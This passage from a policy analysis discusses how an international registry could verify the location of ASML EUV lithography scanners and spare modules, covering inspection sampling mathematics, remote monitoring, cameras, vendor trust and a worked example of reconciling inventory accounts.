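Matching serial numbers also proves little if someone has moved the number to other equipment. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the case, the servers had already gone to China, and the inspectors were to see non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors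 should check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for tampering on labels, and test whether the equipment works.

The last test is very strong for an installed scanner, because a replica would have to print a wafer, and anyone who could build a working replica would not need to steal the original. The test is useless for a scanner in crates. A fake wafer stage only has to look right from the outside and weigh about the right amount, so inspectors would have to unpack loose modules and check their engraved numbers or, for mirrors, their surface errors.

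Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking chip owners at random to send particular chips to an American embassy or consulate within a day or two. This would be impossible with a scanner, but it might work for collectors, which already travel to repair centres all the time. Each month, the registrar could name a few spare collectors for the vendor to send in for opening and testing. It would be foolish to ship a set of projection optics across the world just to prove that it exists, so the inspector should travel to the optics instead.

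### How many crates to open

Inspectors can read the seals on every crate, and they should open any crate whose seal is broken or has the wrong number. Opening any other crate breaks a good seal, and someone has to move the crate into a cleanroom first because dust can ruin optics. For these crates, opening a random sample may be enough. The size of the sample depends on how large a loss it is meant to detect.

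If an account lists N items, d of them are missing or false, and inspectors check n at random, then

chance of a catch = 1 − C(N−d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of different samples of n items that the inspectors could draw from N. C(N−d, n) is the number of those samples that contain only good items. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the inspectors see nothing wrong.

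| Items in the account | Missing or false | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 38 |
| 40 | 2 | 31 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1,900 |
| 2,000 | 5 | About 900 |
| 2,000 | 20 | About 280 |

With 40 scanners and one missing, the inspectors would have to check 38, so they should count all 40. With 2,000 spare modules and 20 missing, about 280 checks would be enough. Once an account is large, its size matters little if the share missing stays the same. For 20,000 modules with 200 missing, the inspectors would still need only about 300 checks.

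The treaty's negotiators would have to decide how many missing modules to accept, which depends on what a thief could do with them. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that the gains would be limited. They write that physical access could speed up learning about components and subsystems and reveal some of the design choices. It could not provide the experience of making the parts work together, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine, all of which a country needs to run the technology at competitive performance and scale.

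This is a good reason to tolerate a few missing droplet generators, but a weaker reason to tolerate missing optics. A government that wanted a modest number of advanced chips in secret might not care whether its scanner was competitive, and it might already have engineers who had learned at ASML how the parts fit together.

The registrar should therefore split the list. If 60 of the 2,000 modules are sets of projection optics, inspectors should check all 60. If 20 of the remaining 1,940 modules were missing, a random sample of about 270 would still have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one of the losses. This takes 330 checks in total, only 50 more than before, and inspectors would be certain to find even one missing set of optics, provided they can recognise a fake.

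The formula is too optimistic if inspectors sometimes fail to recognize a replica. Suppose they recognize one four times out of five. If 20 of the 2,000 modules are replicas and inspectors check 280, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95 percent to about 91. If one of 40 scanners is false, the chance of catching it falls to 80 percent, even if they check all 40.

The formula also assumes that inspectors draw their sample from the whole list, which is inconvenient when the modules are in 20 warehouses. If inspectors instead choose three warehouses at random and check all 100 modules in each, they make 300 checks but have only a 15 percent chance of choosing the right warehouse if all 20 missing modules came from one. Stealing from a single warehouse is also easiest, because it needs the fewest accomplices. Inspectors should check a few modules in every warehouse, and could do some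 of the checks by video if they can't travel to all of them.

### Monitoring from a distance

ASML says that it would notice a scanner losing its connection and that customers can't move one without its help. These assurances are good evidence about a scanner that is printing wafers in a fab, and a registry should use them.

However, the alarm can't cover spare modules, which never had a connection, or scanners that technicians have switched off for a journey. On an average day, about 24 EUV scanners are being installed, two to six are in transit and perhaps five are in storage, so 31 to 35 complete scanners may be sending nothing. That total, which excludes retired machines and all spares, is about a tenth of the number in operation.

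The point about needing ASML's help has a similar weakness. ASML's engineers are needed to take the scanner apart and to make it print again, but once it is in crates, any haulier with a suitable lorry can take it somewhere else. The new owner would still struggle to make it work, but a registry is supposed to record where a scanner is whether it works or not.

Proposals for tracking AI chips have the same limitation. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and fairly cheap, at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. But a chip can reply only when it is installed and connected, and they acknowledge that the method would miss chips diverted during shipping.

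They also describe ways to cheat, such as sending the traffic by a roundabout route to disguise where a chip is. With a scanner, the reply would come from its computer, a small and replaceable part, so a dishonest owner could leave the computer connected in the fab while secretly removing the optics. To prevent this, the messages would have to include readings that only a working scanner could produce, such as the alignment errors of recent wafers. An owner with enough old data might be able to fake those too, although ASML's engineers would probably notice eventually that the machine had stopped behaving like a real one.

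Cameras are more promising for unpowered items, because they work without the item having to do anything. The IAEA already watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that show any tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Cameras suit storerooms particularly well, because nothing should move in a locked store with ten crates in it, so any movement is worth a phone call. On a factory floor, people move modules all day, and someone has to work out which movements matter. Chipmakers would presumably also object less to a camera in a storeroom than to one beside a working scanner.

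The IAEA can also use a "laser curtain", which combines cameras with laser scanners that detect anything crossing a line around the guarded items. Anyone trying to deceive the inspectors would have to fool both instruments at once. This matters more now that AI can generate convincing live video of a stocked storeroom when the real one is empty.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest several defences against false video. Each camera would have a cryptographic certificate identifying it and would be visible to at least one other camera. In a live inspection, the auditor would control the encrypted connection and give unexpected instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. For scanner modules, the auditor might ask a warehouse worker to turn a stage around and show the number engraved underneath. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video as less effective than a visit. It would be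 a sensible way to check collectors in a distant depot, but would work poorly for projection optics.

### Why a rival would not take the vendor's word

All of ASML's monitoring data goes to ASML, so another government has to trust the company as well as the machines. One reason to trust it is that it could lose both its licences and its customers if it were proven to have lied about EUV in China. Fouquet also said that ASML's commercial reputation was very important to the company, according to 驱动之家.

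But a treaty would need evidence that persuades a suspicious government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) aims for checks that would work even against states determined to hide what they are doing, and it lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for security features that manufacturers build into AI chips. From China's point of view, ASML is an untrusted supplier because it needs Dutch export licences and, for some of its business, American ones. If ASML told Beijing that the United States had no undeclared scanners, Beijing would reasonably wonder whether Washington had told the company what to say. Even American officials, whose government is allied with ASML's, were not satisfied with the company's word in 2026. Gilli and colleagues noted at the end of July that no evidence for the American suspicion had become public either, so each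 side was asking for trust in information that only it could see.

One partial solution is to send the scanner's data to the registrar and ASML at the same time, through a device that experts from both sides have examined. Baker and colleagues propose similar mutually vetted devices for reading the traffic between AI chips. The device would make it harder for ASML to edit the data afterwards, but it would still rely on ASML's sensors and would not help check equipment in a crate.

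The other solution is to have several sources that would not all give the same false account. Baker and colleagues recommend largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They think these could be ready sooner than the technical layers, though nobody knows how well they would work. For scanners and their modules, the chance that someone would reveal a move depends on the size of the item. Moving an EUV machine takes three aircraft, 20 lorries and a team of engineers, any of whom might talk, whereas two people with a van could take a droplet generator.

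These layers are also the main hope of finding a scanner that was never declared, because a count can only confirm or contradict a declaration. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its inspections of declared facilities failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began using a much wider range of information about each state, as Avellar and Grunewald recount. A lithography registry could likewise miss an undeclared scanner even if its physical inventory were perfect.

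### An invented year

Suppose that a registry keeps three accounts for off-fleet scanners: one for the imaginary vendor, one for all the research centres and one for transit. It is a busier year than in the earlier example. The inspectors freeze movements on 31 December and find the following:

| Account | Opening | In | Out | Book inventory | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 20 | 50 registrations, 4 receipts | 53 dispatches, 1 dismantling | 20 | 20 |
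| Research | 12 | 2 receipts | 1 dispatch | 13 | 13 |
| Transit | 6 | 59 | 57 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | | | 41 | 40 |

Of the 59 scanners that went into transit, 53 came from the vendor, 1 from a research centre and 5 from fabs. Of the 57 that came out, 51 went to fabs, 4 to the vendor and 2 to research centres. Each of these figures must also appear in another account, so the registrar can check the transit line against the other two and against the fabs, which should report 51 arrivals and 5 departures.

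The off-fleet total rises from 38 to 41. Movements between the three accounts don't affect this total, so the increase of 3 comes from 50 registrations plus 5 scanners from fabs, less 51 to fabs and 1 that the vendor dismantled. The vendor's own account stands at 20 on both dates, but 54 scanners entered it during the year and 54 left, which can't be seen from the year-end totals alone.

**The late scanner.** One of the eight scanners in transit left a fab on 20 November, was due by 20 December, and has no matching arrival in any account. The other seven left in December. The software would have flagged the late scanner on 21 December, so the inspectors would already be looking for it when the freeze began. The transit total would not have revealed the problem, because the arithmetic is right (6 + 59 − 57 = 8) and a total of eight is not very suspicious. If every scanner spends the full 30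 days in transit, 59 dispatches a year give an average of about 4.8 in transit at a time, and about one check in eight would find 8 or more by chance.

Inspectors might find an overdue scanner at its destination, where the fab would have one more scanner on the floor than on its books. If the frame numbers agreed, a late form would explain both the extra scanner at the fab and the one missing from transit. They might instead find it in an airport warehouse with its seals intact, in which case the transit entry was correct and the scanner was only late. If it was in neither place, the registrar could start a search with the frame number, the custodian and the date the seals were last read.

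**The missing module.** Now suppose that a wafer stage has also disappeared. The scanner accounts can't show this, because the vendor still has 20 scanners and should have 20. The evidence is in the account for its spares pool:

71 + 40 new + 10 from the dismantled scanner + 96 returned − 100 sent out − 6 destroyed = 111

The inspectors find 110 modules, one fewer than the 111 in the accounts. When they compare the numbers, they find that the missing module is a wafer stage that entered the pool in June, when technicians took the old scanner apart. Somebody must have taken it out of the store without recording a dispatch. The pool also has four open exchanges, because it sent out 100 replacements and got back only 96 old modules, but these don't explain the gap because the 111 never included unreturned modules. If the inspectors had checked a random 60 of the 111 modules, they would have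 had only a 54 percent chance of discovering that the stage was missing.

If the vendor had never registered the same stage after the scanner was dismantled, a count would not reveal its disappearance, because the registered total and the inspectors' count would both be 110. The loss would show only in the dismantled scanner's entry, which would link to nine modules instead of ten, so the registrar should check those links before the inspectors set out.

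Each difference needs a deadline for an explanation, and a surplus deserves as much attention as a shortage. To a registrar, an extra scanner on a factory floor means either that another account is one short or that someone has built or hidden a machine outside the system.

### Comparing ASML's public totals

Outsiders can attempt a crude version of this reconciliation for EUV. ASML's list had 314 operating scanners and 26 retired ones, 340 in all. If ASML sold every machine exactly once and recorded each sale on delivery, its total EUV sales up to the spring of 2026 should be about 340 machines.

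ASML recorded 48 EUV sales in 2025 and 44 in 2024. With the 26 it sold in 2019, that makes 118, which leaves 222 for all the other years. If sales from 2020 to 2023 averaged between 35 a year, ASML's plan for 2020, and 44 a year, the 2024 figure, those four years would account for 140 to 176. Five months of 2026 at the 2025 rate would add 20. That would leave between 26 and 62 scanners for the years before 2019, when ASML was selling pre-production machines and the first production models.

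That is believable, so the totals give no sign of a large hidden stock. But the estimate has a range of 36 scanners, which is more than the whole retired list, and the American suspicion was about one. Using the exact sales for each year would remove most of that uncertainty. The sum would still not be directly comparable with 340, because sales and machines are different things:

| Reason for a difference | Effect on the sum of sales | Likely size |
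|---|---|---|
| Scanners still being installed | Above 340, unless ASML calls them operating | About 24 |
| New scanners in storage | Above 340, for the same reason | Perhaps 5 |
| Used scanners that ASML bought back and sold again | Above 340 | Unknown |
| Scanners that run before the customer has accepted them | Below 340 | A few, mostly High NA |
| Prototypes and training machines that ASML never sold | Below 340, if ASML counted them | Unknown |

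Comparing recorded sales with installed machines can easily mislead. For example, ten High NA systems were running at customers' sites in September 2026, but ASML recorded six sales in 2024 and 2025. Sales in 2026 and machines still awaiting acceptance probably account for the other four.

Revenue is an even worse guide to the number of machines than sales. ASML upgraded so many EUV scanners at customers' sites in 2025 that a substantial part of what would have been EUV system revenue appeared as service revenue. Dividing system revenue by a typical price would therefore give the wrong number of machines.

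An exact match would be a little surprising. With about 24 scanners being installed, the sum of sales should be somewhat above 340, unless ASML counts those machines as operating. A sum of exactly 340 might mean that it does, or that several of the differences in the table happened to cancel. It would give no information about where any scanner was, about spare modules, or about a machine that ASML had built and never sold. Because ASML supplied both sets of figures, their agreement would show mainly that the company was consistent.

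A gap would not prove that a scanner was in China. Machines still being installed could easily explain a sum of 365. A sum of 400 would be much harder to explain, and governments should then ask ASML for the frame numbers. A sum well below 340 would suggest that the list included prototypes or other machines that ASML had never sold. Knowing this would settle one of the questions about what ASML means by "every" machine.

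Comparing frame numbers would be far more convincing than comparing totals. 驱动之家 reports that ASML responded to the American suspicion with a list of its machines, so the numbers presumably exist in one place. Inspectors could check them against Zeiss's deliveries of optical columns and the chipmakers' asset registers. To hide one scanner from that check, ASML, Zeiss and at least one customer would probably all have to falsify their records for the same machine.
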